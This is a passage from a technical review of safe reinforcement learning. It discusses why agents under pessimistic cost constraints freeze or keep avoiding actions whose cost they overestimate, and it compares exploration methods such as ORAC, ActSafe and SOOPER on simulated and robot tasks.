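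Small design details affect how easily a planner falls back on minimizing cost. In Ma and colleagues' version, 49 acceptable sequences out of 500 are too few, so the planner ignores reward when it selects among sequences. The planner of Liu and colleagues (2020) also draws 500 sequences, but it selects for the lowest cost only if none is acceptable. With 49 acceptable sequences, it would keep the 12 with the highest reward. It is pessimistic in a different way, because it assigns each simulated step the highest cost that any network in its ensemble predicts. It did not freeze in Safety Gym. On the simplest task, it had 16 violations in the first 10,000 steps, compared with 184 for a similar planner that subtracted a large penalty from reward, and it earned only slightly less reward. It also planned only eight steps ahead, so uncertainty could build up less than over a horizon of 30.

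A planner can instead lower its safety standard. In *LS3* (2021), a method for robots that learn from camera images, a plan must end in a state that a classifier scores as safe, with a required score that starts at 0.8. If no plan qualifies, the planner multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search, so the required score falls to 0.64, then 0.51, and continues to fall until a plan qualifies. The planner still optimizes for reward throughout. This makes the agent less likely to freeze, but it accepts more risk in the situations where safety is least certain.

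### Which agents failed on the button tasks

Bethell and colleagues tested agents with and without pessimistic cost estimates in deployment. In the two CarButton tasks, a car has to press the correct button within 1,000 steps while avoiding hazards and three wrong buttons. CarButton2 has more hazards. The table gives the share of ten deployment runs in which the car succeeded.

| Method | Pessimistic cost estimate | CarButton1 | CarButton2 |
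|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | No | 90% | 100% |
| PID-Lagrangian | No | 0% | 0% |
| Plain critic | No | 50% | 0% |
| Conservative critic | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| Bethell and colleagues' critic | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Stooke and colleagues designed PID-Lagrangian to damp swings in λ. Its cars never pressed the correct button and incurred no cost, as expected of frozen agents. The plain critic's cars also incurred no cost on either task. The conservative critic failed less often than the plain one, and its failures do not look like freezing because its average cost was above the limit on both tasks. The agents that most clearly froze did not use pessimistic estimates, so these runs do not show that such estimates are the main cause of freezing.

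On CarButton1, the two critics differ by only two successes out of ten, which could easily be chance. On CarButton2, one critic had eight successes and the other had none, which is very unlikely to be chance if the runs are independent. But if the runs all used the same trained policy, they would share its faults and be weaker evidence of how another round of training would turn out.

On CarButton2, the agent with the plain critic solved episodes early in training, but its total number of successes levelled off at around episode 1,000, which suggests that it lost the ability to solve them. A rise in λ would explain this. Bethell and colleagues update λ from the cost the agent actually incurs, so a critic that underestimates hazards could allow many early violations, which would raise λ until reward hardly counts. If so, a conservative critic might even protect an agent from freezing by preventing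 those violations. Testing this conjecture would require the history of λ in each run.

An agent can have a low success rate without freezing. Another method in the same tests, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, succeeded in 30 per cent of runs on CarButton2. Its cars were moving, but badly, with an average cost of about 100, twenty times the limit.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer can usually separate these causes by recording λ, the penalty's share of predicted cost and the unused budget throughout training.

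The unused budget is C minus the measured cost. The frozen running robot left 96 per cent of its budget unused, but an agent that has not yet learned the task also leaves budget unused. After 100,000 steps of the running task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 670.2 and a cost of 97.6, identical to those of PPO without a constraint. The multiplier evidently had no effect up to that point, and the agent was under the limit because it could not yet run fast. When the cost limit is zero, as in Car-Racing, there is no budget to leave unused, so this measure cannot be used to detect freezing.

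The value of λ means little by itself because it depends on the units of reward and cost. It is more useful to record λ times the slope of predicted cost, divided by the slope of predicted reward. If this ratio is far above 1 while the agent is well within its limit, the multiplier is suppressing reward. The history of λ also helps to show why. If λ rose during real violations and has not yet come down, the cause is its slow recovery. If it keeps rising while measured cost is below the limit, the algorithm must be updating it from inflated estimates. This can happen with Bharadhwaj and colleagues' update because it uses the conservative critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) avoids the problem by updating λ from the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of recent episode costs, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

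For a policy with predicted cost Ĵ_c and total uncertainty U, the penalty κU makes up κU/(Ĵ_c + κU) of the pessimistic cost estimate. If the predicted cost is 5 and the penalty is 35, this share is 87.5 per cent, and the penalty alone exceeds a cost limit of 25, so the policy is excluded. A conservative critic has no separate penalty term, but the developer can train a plain critic on the same data and compare the two, although the plain critic may be wrong about actions the agent has rarely tried.

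With a planner, the most direct check is to count how many candidate plans meet the limit with and without the penalty. If none of 500 plans passes at κ = 10 but 300 pass at κ = 0, the penalty has triggered the fallback. If none passes even at κ = 0, either every plan really is dangerous or the model is badly wrong, and reducing the penalty will not help. The developer can run this test entirely inside the world model, without putting the robot or anyone near it at risk.

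## Whether avoidance keeps a wrong cost estimate alive

A robot that freezes or keeps to familiar routes stops gathering data about everywhere else. If it overestimates the cost of a short cut, it avoids the short cut and records no new data that could lower the estimate. The next round of training starts with the same overestimate, so the robot avoids the short cut again, a cycle of self-perpetuating pessimism. An underestimate is less persistent because it leads the robot to take the short cut and record the real cost.

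### A worked example

Suppose an action has a true mean cost of 3, its outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the cost limit is 5. The action is therefore permitted. After n trials, the agent keeps it only if

sample mean + 2κ/√n ≤ 5.

2/√n is the standard error of the sample mean, so κ is the number of standard errors the agent adds for safety. The table gives the chance that the action fails this test after a given number of trials.

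| Trials | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The lower rows assume that the agent completes all the trials whatever it observes. In that case, even κ = 2 does little lasting harm, because 25 trials almost always clear the action. But an agent that acts on its own estimates may drop the action after one trial, which leaves n at 1 and the estimate unchanged. With κ = 2, this happens 84 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps the action at first can still drop it after a later run of bad luck. With κ = 0, an agent drops the action at some point about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after the first trial.

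An action with a true mean cost of 7 is over the limit. With κ = 0, the agent has a 16 per cent chance of accepting it after one lucky trial, the same as its chance of rejecting the safe action after one unlucky trial. Only the rejection lasts, because an agent that has accepted the dangerous action keeps taking it, and the average observed cost soon climbs past 5.

Raising the penalty coefficient κ from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of accepting the dangerous action after one trial from 16 to 2 per cent, but raises the chance of rejecting the safe one from 16 to 50 per cent. An agent that rejects the safe action may never discover its mistake.

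### The hot stove effect

The general theory comes from research on how organisations learn. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that a learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and novel ones. The bias weakens if the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. But these changes also make it more likely to persist with options that are bad, which for a safe agent would mean more violations.

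An agent rarely abandons part of its environment completely, since random variation in its actions takes it back now and then. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias survives in this case too. Suppose a learner samples an option k times, then takes h more samples if the average looks good and only l more if it looks bad. If the dividing line is the true mean and the outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the final average is too pessimistic by

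σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the error is 0.141σ, and about 59 per cent of learners end up overestimating the cost. For the action in the worked example, the average estimated cost would be 3.28 instead of 3. The bias arises because the learner takes ten more samples after a low first estimate but only one after a high one, so high estimates are corrected less. The bias is proportional to σ, so it is largest for the options with the most variable costs. It disappears as samples accumulate, but an agent that seldom visits a place collects them slowly.

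Avoidance can still skew the estimates of a learner that weighs its evidence correctly. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, have no bias when averaged over all the options they might face. But if outcomes and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners end with an estimate more pessimistic than the prior mean, while a minority with strongly favourable estimates balances them.

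Meacham and Bergstrom (2018), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, go further and give their learner the best possible strategy. A fox comes across a series of burrows, each holding either a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth −1. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox initially considers the two environments equally likely, has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step, and learns only by digging. Meacham and Bergstrom compute the strategy with the highest expected lifetime reward, taking into account what the fox would learn from each dig.

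After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of the foxes in the good environment believe that they are probably in the bad one, while only 0.2 per cent of those in the bad environment make the opposite mistake. The first figure follows from the best strategy, under which the fox gives up once it has met two more badgers than rabbits. In the good environment, the chance that badgers ever lead by one is 1/3, so the chance that they ever lead by two is (1/3)², or about 11.1 per cent.

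A more optimistic rule would rescue some of these foxes, but it would lower the average payoff because the extra digging would harm foxes in the bad environment. When trials can do harm, even a rule that learns well will therefore leave some learners stuck in self-perpetuating pessimism. The share of trapped foxes rises when badgers do more harm relative to the value of a rabbit, and when the fox has fewer future burrows in which to use what it learns. The same strategy produces both successful and trapped foxes, so the average outcome can hide the problem. To check a learning agent for this problem, researchers can train it many times from different random starting points and count how many runs get stuck.

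### What breaks the loop

An overestimate of an action's cost is permanent only if the agent never tries the action at random, learns nothing relevant from its other experience, receives no outside data and never relaxes κ.

Random trials are the simplest way to correct a wrong estimate. If the agent in the worked example takes the rejected action in one episode out of 100, it reaches nine trials after about 800 more episodes, and by then the estimate has probably fallen far enough for the agent to accept the action. But the agent cannot tell this action from the one with a cost of 7, so it has to try both at random.

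Noise also works poorly for continuous actions, such as setting the force on a wheel. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, studied agents that train two critics to predict reward and use the lower prediction. If that prediction has a false peak, the policy narrows around it and the agent stops trying the distant actions that would expose the error. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. The usual remedy, a bonus for random behaviour, stops the policy from narrowing completely but does not push it away from the false peak. The noise also samples opposite directions equally often, so many trials repeat actions that earlier versions of the policy already covered.

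Deliberate optimism in a small share of trials is more effective. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a sequence of customers who choose between two products after seeing all earlier reviews. Suppose each customer judges both products by the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. If each product starts with N₀ reviews and the products differ little in quality, the chance that nobody ever picks the better one is at least of the order of 1/√N₀. This bound holds whether the pessimism is mild or extreme, probably because customers mark down both products and the penalties largely cancel. A safe agent compares one penalised cost with a fixed limit, so nothing cancels, and κ has the large effect seen in the worked example.

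Banihashem and colleagues also show that if a fraction q of the customers use the optimistic end of the interval instead, the long-run loss shrinks exponentially with η, a measure of how wide the intervals are. This adds a one-off loss of order η/q. An agent can copy this by using an optimistic policy to collect data and a cautious one for everything else.

Experience elsewhere can also correct the estimate if the agent's model connects the two. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when this happens for a learner that always takes the option that looks best. The learner reliably finds the best option if knowing the true value of any inferior option is enough to prove it inferior, as when there are two options whose average rewards add up to a known total. Otherwise there is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a false model of the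 environment that makes an inferior option the best one and correctly predicts everything the learner sees while taking that option. The learner then has some chance of staying with the inferior option forever.

If a robot always drives around a room, its records are as consistent with the short cut through the room being deadly as with it being harmless. Slivkins and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows rewards vary smoothly from one option to the next can get stuck in almost all such problems. The learner does better when its circumstances vary and rewards depend on them linearly, which suggests that changing the robot's starting point and the room's layout could help. Their results extend to episodic reinforcement learning, but the learner they study has no uncertainty penalty, and the probability of getting stuck that they prove may be very small.

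An agent can also learn about an action without taking it. In a second version of the fox model, the fox hears noises from each burrow before it decides whether to dig. Badgers are louder in the good environment, which makes them easier to recognise there. Even a fox that walks away learns a little, so none stays wrong forever. After 20 burrows, however, 8.8 per cent of foxes in the good environment still believe that it is bad, while 4.5 per cent make the opposite mistake. The noises can also mislead some foxes into concluding that they live in the bad environment without ever having met a badger. Meacham and Bergstrom add that forcing the wrongly pessimistic foxes to dig would correct their belief, which they compare to exposure therapy for anxiety. A robot might learn about an action it avoids from a camera, another robot's records or a human demonstration.

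Finally, the designer can lower κ. In the worked example, lowering κ from 2 to 0 after one trial would reduce the share of agents that reject the action from 84 to 16 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent observed a cost above 5, so they would still reject the action without the penalty. Only new data or an optimistic estimate could lead them to accept it.

An agent can also seek out the missing data. Wendl and colleagues reward their agent for exploring dynamics it has not yet learned, and its pessimistic bound on cost tightens as it completes more episodes.

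### Why a fixed data set is different

Some agents learn entirely from existing records, such as logs of human driving, and never act during training. Avoidance cannot reduce the data available to them, because that data is fixed whatever policy they learn. Pessimism is therefore better justified for these agents.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain this with an asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating a policy's value. Suppose an agent picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Underestimates do little damage as long as at least one good policy isn't underestimated. But a single large overestimate can ruin the outcome, because the agent will select the overestimated policy, just as a planner picks routes whose cost its model underestimates.

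Buckman and colleagues express this as a bound on the return that the agent loses. Let u be the uncertainty about some good policy, u_max the uncertainty about whichever policy the data cover worst, and α the degree of pessimism, from 0 to 1. If the good policy is the best one, the loss is at most

(1 + α)u + (1 − α)u_max.

If the uncertainty about the good policy, u, is 1 and the largest uncertainty about any policy, u_max, is 20, an agent without pessimism can lose up to 21, while a fully pessimistic agent can lose at most 2. Full pessimism doubles the loss that uncertainty about the good policy can cause, but the limit no longer depends on policies that nobody tried, so good records of one good policy are enough to keep it low.

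This reasoning only partly carries over to an agent that collects its own data. If such an agent overestimates a policy's value, it runs the policy, gets a lower return than expected and corrects the estimate, whereas with fixed data the error would remain. But if it underestimates a policy's cost, it may violate the safety constraint before it can correct the estimate. A safe agent therefore still has a reason to be pessimistic, as it would with fixed data, but its pessimism also determines which data it collects next.

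### Testing the loop in a maze

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used a small simulated maze, GuardedMaze, in which an agent starts at a random point in the lower left quarter and can take either of two paths to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 on reaching the goal. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps.

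The short path crosses a cell where a guard is present with a fixed probability in each episode. McCarthy and colleagues set this probability at 15 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in another. The agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. Crossing the cell costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5.

The short path has an average cost of 4.7 in the first version and 3.8 in the second, so it satisfies a limit on expected cost. The risk-averse agents have a stricter limit, under which the CVaR, here the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, must not exceed 5. The guard is present in all of those episodes, so the short path has a CVaR of 20 and the agents should take the long path. An agent that takes neither path ends with −32 points, ignoring a small bonus in one cell, while an agent that reaches the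 goal by any route gets at least −16.

McCarthy and colleagues compared three agents:

- SAC-Lagrangian limits only the expected cost. It combines soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that reuses old data, with a Lagrange multiplier.
- WCSAC, or worst-case soft actor-critic, limits the CVaR. Its safety critic learns the whole distribution of future cost and averages the worst part.
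- ORAC, or optimistic risk-averse actor-critic, is McCarthy and colleagues' own method. It learns in the same way as WCSAC but chooses its actions differently while it collects data.

They trained each agent ten times in each version of the maze, for 500,000 steps, with a different random seed each time.

| Chance of a guard | Agent | Seeds that found the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
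| 15% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | – |
| 15% | WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 10 of 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | – |
| 10% | WCSAC | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path every time, as its looser constraint allows. McCarthy and colleagues observed WCSAC getting stuck in policies that took neither path, although the long path was always within its limit.

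McCarthy and colleagues counted every failed run as 500,000 steps, so their average step counts partly reflect how often each method failed. In the first version, WCSAC's six successful runs averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than the 230,000 for ORAC's successful runs. In the second version, successful runs averaged 250,000 steps for WCSAC and about 204,000 for ORAC. ORAC got stuck less often in both versions, but its successful runs were faster only in the second.

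### How ORAC chooses its actions

ORAC adapts the exploration rule of Ciosek and colleagues, which concerns reward alone, to problems with a cost limit. The agent has two reward critics and, in the maze, two cost critics. Disagreement between critics serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. While it collects data, the agent uses two optimistic estimates:

- for reward, the critics' average prediction plus 3 times their standard deviation;
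- for cost, the critics' average prediction minus 2 times their standard deviation, calculated at each level of the cost distribution and then averaged over the worst outcomes.

The agent is thus optimistic where it lacks data but still averse to risk from chance. It would avoid a cell where both critics predict a 15 per cent chance of a guard, but it is more willing to enter one where they disagree.

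It then combines the two estimates into a single score, reward − λ̄ × cost, with the adjusted weight

λ̄ = λ − (C − optimistic cost),

which can never fall below zero. Suppose the learned multiplier λ is 3 and the limit C is 5. If the optimistic cost is 4, λ̄ falls to 2 and the agent pursues reward more freely. If the optimistic cost is 7, λ̄ rises to 5 and the agent turns away.

WCSAC draws each action from a bell curve centred on the action its policy prefers. ORAC shifts that centre in the direction that raises the score fastest. The shift starts at four of the curve's standard deviations and shrinks steadily to zero over training. ORAC stores what happens and updates its critics, its policy and λ exactly as WCSAC does, without the optimistic estimates. McCarthy and colleagues also gave both agents the same number of cost critics.

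This makes the comparison close to a controlled experiment on the loop. ORAC trains towards the same objective as WCSAC, so if that objective made the long path unattractive even to an agent with ample data, ORAC would have rejected the path too. The two agents differ only in the data they collect, so missing data must account for at least some of WCSAC's failures. McCarthy and colleagues attribute those failures to an overestimate of the long path's cost. The success rates are not enough to confirm this, because ORAC is also optimistic about reward. A stuck agent may have overestimated the cost of the long path, or it may not have learned that there was a goal at the end. Recording the critics' estimates for the long path in the stuck runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

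### A rival explanation

A risk-averse agent can also fail because it ignores good episodes it has already experienced. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, created GuardedMaze to demonstrate this problem, which they call blindness to success. Their version subtracts the guard's fee from the return instead of using a separate cost signal. The agents they criticise sample a batch of episodes and learn only from those with the worst returns, for example the bottom 5 per cent.

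Early in training, up to 90 per cent of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and ended with the same low return. The bottom 5 per cent of returns were then identical, so the agent had nothing to learn from, and any success elsewhere in the batch went unused. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst quarter of episodes have the same return and the agent learns from the bottom 5 per cent of batches of 400, its chance of escaping this state within a million updates is below one in ten million. Their remedy includes starting with no risk aversion and introducing it gradually. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) reports the same failure in a similar maze and also attributes it to vanishing gradients.

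This explanation fits WCSAC less well. WCSAC applies its worst-case measure only to cost and uses the average for reward, so a successful episode does raise the predicted reward of the actions that led to it. Changing how data is collected also would not obviously help an agent that discards its successes. Under Greenberg and colleagues' account, the identical failures would have to fall below 5 per cent of episodes before the agent could learn from its successes. ORAC's results therefore favour missing data as the explanation, although they do not rule out some contribution from weak gradients.

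### How far the result reaches

With only ten seeds, neither maze gives convincing evidence alone of a difference between ORAC and WCSAC. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance is about 0.09 in the first version of the maze and 0.07 in the second. If all 40 runs are treated as independent, the combined probability is about 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

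In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze and did not explore the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues placed a bonus of 1 point there. Both ORAC and the agent it was compared with had this bonus, so it does not explain the difference between them. But placing it required knowing where the solution lay, and ORAC's success rate could be lower without it.

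The maze is also an indirect test of uncertainty penalties, because WCSAC is averse to aleatoric risk (the random appearance of the guard) and adds no penalty κu for lack of data. The experiment supports the claim that avoiding a path leaves the agent without data about it, which leads to a poor policy, whatever caused the avoidance. It does not measure how often an uncertainty penalty starts this process. Such a penalty might start it more readily, because it is largest where the agent has no data.

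Optimistic data collection makes training less safe. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe final policy but does not guarantee safe exploration. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested the same style of exploration in three simulated driving scenarios with a cost limit close to zero. It led to between 3,215 and 3,837 collisions and departures from the road per scenario during training. Their own method, which removes the parts of each exploratory step that would raise cost or lower reward, led to between 1,123 and 1,794 such events.

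Missing data is not always the main obstacle. On navigation tasks in which the robot rarely incurs a cost, Li and colleagues found that ORAC-style exploration made almost no difference. They consider the main obstacle to be that their critics underestimated cost early in training, which is the opposite of the error that McCarthy and colleagues propose for the maze. In the overtaking scenario, the agent with ORAC-style exploration ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test episodes, while Li and colleagues' own method never did. This shows that an agent can explore optimistically and still learn to hang back, although the driving results come from a single training run per method.

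## Exploring within the safe set to shrink the penalty

An agent can correct an overestimate of an action's cost without taking that action, as long as the actions it is allowed to take provide information about it. Suppose a car incurs a cost when it skids, and its pessimistic cost estimate permits speeds of up to 5 metres per second. Higher speeds may be harmless, but the car has no data on them. Driving at 5 shows how the tyres grip at that speed, and they probably grip much the same at 5.5. The uncertainty penalty at 5.5 therefore falls, and once the pessimistic cost estimate for that speed drops below the limit, the car can drive at 5.5 and learn about 6.

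The theory usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which widens with distance from the data. In a common version, a precise measurement at one speed leaves a fraction

√(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²))

of the original uncertainty at a speed r away. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the car's behaviour can change with speed. The table assumes a length scale of 2 metres per second.

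| Speed | Uncertainty left after driving at 3 | Uncertainty left after driving at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 89% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 47% |
| 7 | 99% | 80% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Data from the boundary of the permitted range are far more useful than data from the middle. But an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to go there if the best reward it knows of is at 3, so it may never discover that 7 is permitted and more rewarding.

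Many algorithms direct this exploration with two safe sets. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even under the least favourable estimate, and the agent may move only among these. The optimistic set contains every state that could still turn out to be safe. The agent ignores states outside the optimistic set and looks for places in the pessimistic set where new data might certify more states as safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also requires that the agent can reach a new state from the current safe set and return without passing through unsafe states, which excludes a safe state whose only exit is unsafe.

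### How ActSafe expands its safe set

Keeping an explicit set of safe policies is feasible only for simple controllers with a few adjustable parameters. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents a method with a theoretical version that expands such a set and a practical version that can train a neural network with 750,000 parameters.

ActSafe needs at least one policy that is known to satisfy the cost limit C, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Let P(π) be the pessimistic cost of a policy π, the highest expected cost under any plausible model. After each episode, the theoretical version adds a policy π to the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

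P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ C,

where D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much more π can cost than π′. Suppose the limit is 25 and π′ has a true cost of 15 but a pessimistic cost of 22. ActSafe can then add policies within a distance of 3. If more data bring the pessimistic cost of π′ down to 16, it can add policies within a distance of 9, although it has never run any of them.

These steps can be tiny, because D is calculated as if one changed action could affect the cost of the whole episode. Consider an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step. Suppose changing an action moves the next state by up to the same amount, and random noise in the next state has a standard deviation of 0.1. A distance of 9 then limits the new policy to changing each action by less than a millionth.

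During the expansion phase, ActSafe replaces the task's reward with the model's epistemic uncertainty about the current state and action, so it runs the permitted policy that it expects to be most informative. After a fixed number of episodes, n*, it switches to the task's reward. As and colleagues point out that most earlier safe methods with world models have only this second phase. Optimism about reward doesn't replace the expansion phase, because it sends the agent towards states that might yield high reward, and the data needed to expand the safe set may lie elsewhere.

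Assuming that costs and dynamics are smooth and that the model's uncertainty margins are valid, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that after n* episodes the agent can find a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. This set contains the initial safe policies and the policies that m rounds of expansion could add if the agent knew the dynamics almost exactly and stayed at least ε below the cost limit.

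For episodes of length H, the required n* grows at least in proportion to (m + 1)H⁶/ε². Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64, and halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by at least four. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement for continuous states and actions.

The practical version learns an ensemble of world models and replaces the worst-case cost with the penalised cost c + κu, with κ chosen by hand. Exploration reduces the uncertainty u, so the penalty shrinks even though κ stays the same. This version also drops the requirement that a new policy have a neighbour in the safe set, and permits any policy whose penalised cost is within the limit.

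### ActSafe's results

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a pole attached to a moving cart. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever it swung faster than a set speed, and its cost limit was zero. The agents explored for ten episodes and then used what they had learned to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

ActSafe incurred no cost while it learned, unlike two less cautious agents: a version of ActSafe that planned with the model's average prediction, and OPAX, which seeks information without any safety constraint. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. Some of the gap may instead come from the safety limit itself, since OPAX was free to swing too fast. However, a later method by Vignola and colleagues came close to the best possible return on the same two tasks without a violation, so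 the limit probably caused little of the loss.

The larger tests used camera images in Safety Gym, with the usual cost limit of 25 and 5 million training steps. One comparison agent was LAMBDA (As et al., 2022), which also uses pessimistic cost estimates but has no separate expansion phase. ActSafe had slightly lower return than LAMBDA and much lower costs. The loss of return was moderate with a four-legged robot.

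Besides the penalty and the exploration, ActSafe's log-barrier optimiser may help explain the lower cost. It penalises a policy more and more steeply as the policy's estimated cost approaches the limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with a Lagrangian optimiser like LAMBDA's, ActSafe no longer stayed within the limit throughout training. The barrier also reduced return slightly, so it may explain part of ActSafe's lower return.

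All the agents in the image-based tests began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, in which nothing enforced the cost limit. The warm-up was equivalent to 200 full episodes, or 4 per cent of training, and ActSafe's safety record in these tests starts only after it. The ActSafe paper, by As and colleagues, explains that a neural network with random starting weights cannot keep an agent safe without prior knowledge. It suggests that a real robot could collect the warm-up data under supervision.

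In a related test, the agent practised in one simulator for 300,000 steps and then moved to another with different motors and floor friction. Without both pessimism and the log barrier, it did not always stay safe after the move. According to As and colleagues, pessimism sometimes reduced performance there.

ActSafe's clearest advantage came on three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards. In the button task, for example, the robot received no reward until it was almost touching the button. ActSafe far outperformed an agent that explored only for task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once, on the task of driving to a goal. This comparison favours exploration for information, but it does not isolate the benefit of a larger safe set. An agent that explores only for reward may fail because it never finds any, even if every policy it needs is already permitted.

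On the cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, only ActSafe and an agent that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward learned anything useful, and ActSafe did better. ActSafe also learned faster than OPAX, which had no safety constraint. OPAX had not explored enough after a million steps, although it found an optimal policy after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute ActSafe's lead to its smaller search space, which brought it to the rewarding states sooner. The constraint helped the agent learn on this task because good policies lay inside the safe set.

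### Exploring while doing the task

ActSafe may perform very badly at the task during its expansion phase, because the task does not affect how it explores. Wendl and colleagues argue that this phase also wastes computation and exploration on a policy unrelated to the task. Their algorithm, SOOPER, optimizes for reward and information together.

SOOPER starts with a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost the prior policy would incur from that point on. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes control for the rest of the episode. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and costs are not discounted. If the forecast is 12, the total is 22 and the agent continues. If the forecast is 16, the total is 26 and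 the prior policy takes over.

The forecast is for the prior policy, so SOOPER only has to check that it can still hand over control to that policy in time, rather than certify the policy it is exploring with. A car can therefore approach an unfamiliar corner that its prior policy would have avoided, and hand over if the corner looks too risky. ActSafe would have to establish that the entire policy was safe before starting the episode.

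The exploring policy trains in the world model, without a cost constraint. Each simulated run ends where the prior policy would take over in the real environment, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. If the agent can earn more by avoiding the takeover, it learns to do so. This design needs no Lagrange multiplier, which removes one cause of freezing. In a cart-pole test, too small an exploration bonus left the agent with too little data, and too large a bonus reduced its reward during training.

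Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every episode. They also bound its regret over N episodes by √N times a factor that reflects how hard the dynamics are to learn. If that factor grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero. Regret here is measured against the best policy that satisfies the true limit, whereas ActSafe's guarantee covers only the reachable safe set.

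The stronger result relies on the strong assumption that, in every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. A prior policy that drives safely on open floor may violate this assumption if the best route passes through a narrow gap where only a skilled driver avoids a collision. SOOPER might then hand control to the prior policy before the gap each time, however accurate its dynamics model was.

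In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with altered physics and then continued training with the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five, and its return matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car finished with about twice the reward of its prior policy and kept its measured cost within the limit throughout.

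The prior policy took control less often as training went on, as expected if the uncertainty penalty was shrinking. But the agent was also learning to avoid takeovers, so their frequency alone does not measure the penalty. Without the early endings in simulation, the agent continued to incur high costs on the two tasks where Wendl and colleagues tested this.

The quality of the fallback affects how much return an agent loses to pessimism. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER with an agent that braked whenever it judged an action too risky. Both agents started from the same trained policy and obeyed the limit, but the braking agent learned more slowly. An agent collects little reward or information while braking, whereas a useful prior policy lets it continue the task. This may be why raising the penalty weight on the cart and pole did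 not greatly reduce SOOPER's return, although lower weights performed better.

Vignola and colleagues criticise both ActSafe and SOOPER for tightening the cost constraint too much, and they also try to avoid unnecessary exploration. Their agent maximises task reward, but its policy must encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already meets that minimum, the agent does not explore further. Exploration ends when no permitted policy can meet it. On the pendulum, this agent reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

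### Limiting the cost of optimistic exploration

ActSafe and SOOPER both rely on a world model. Li and colleagues propose COX-Q, which uses only critics. It explores optimistically like ORAC, the agent from the maze experiment, but adds a limit on cost.

Like ORAC, COX-Q shifts the policy's preferred action before it collects data. It chooses the direction of this shift using only reward when predicted cost is within the limit. Above the limit, it starts with the direction that best balances reward against cost, then removes any part that would lower reward or raise cost.

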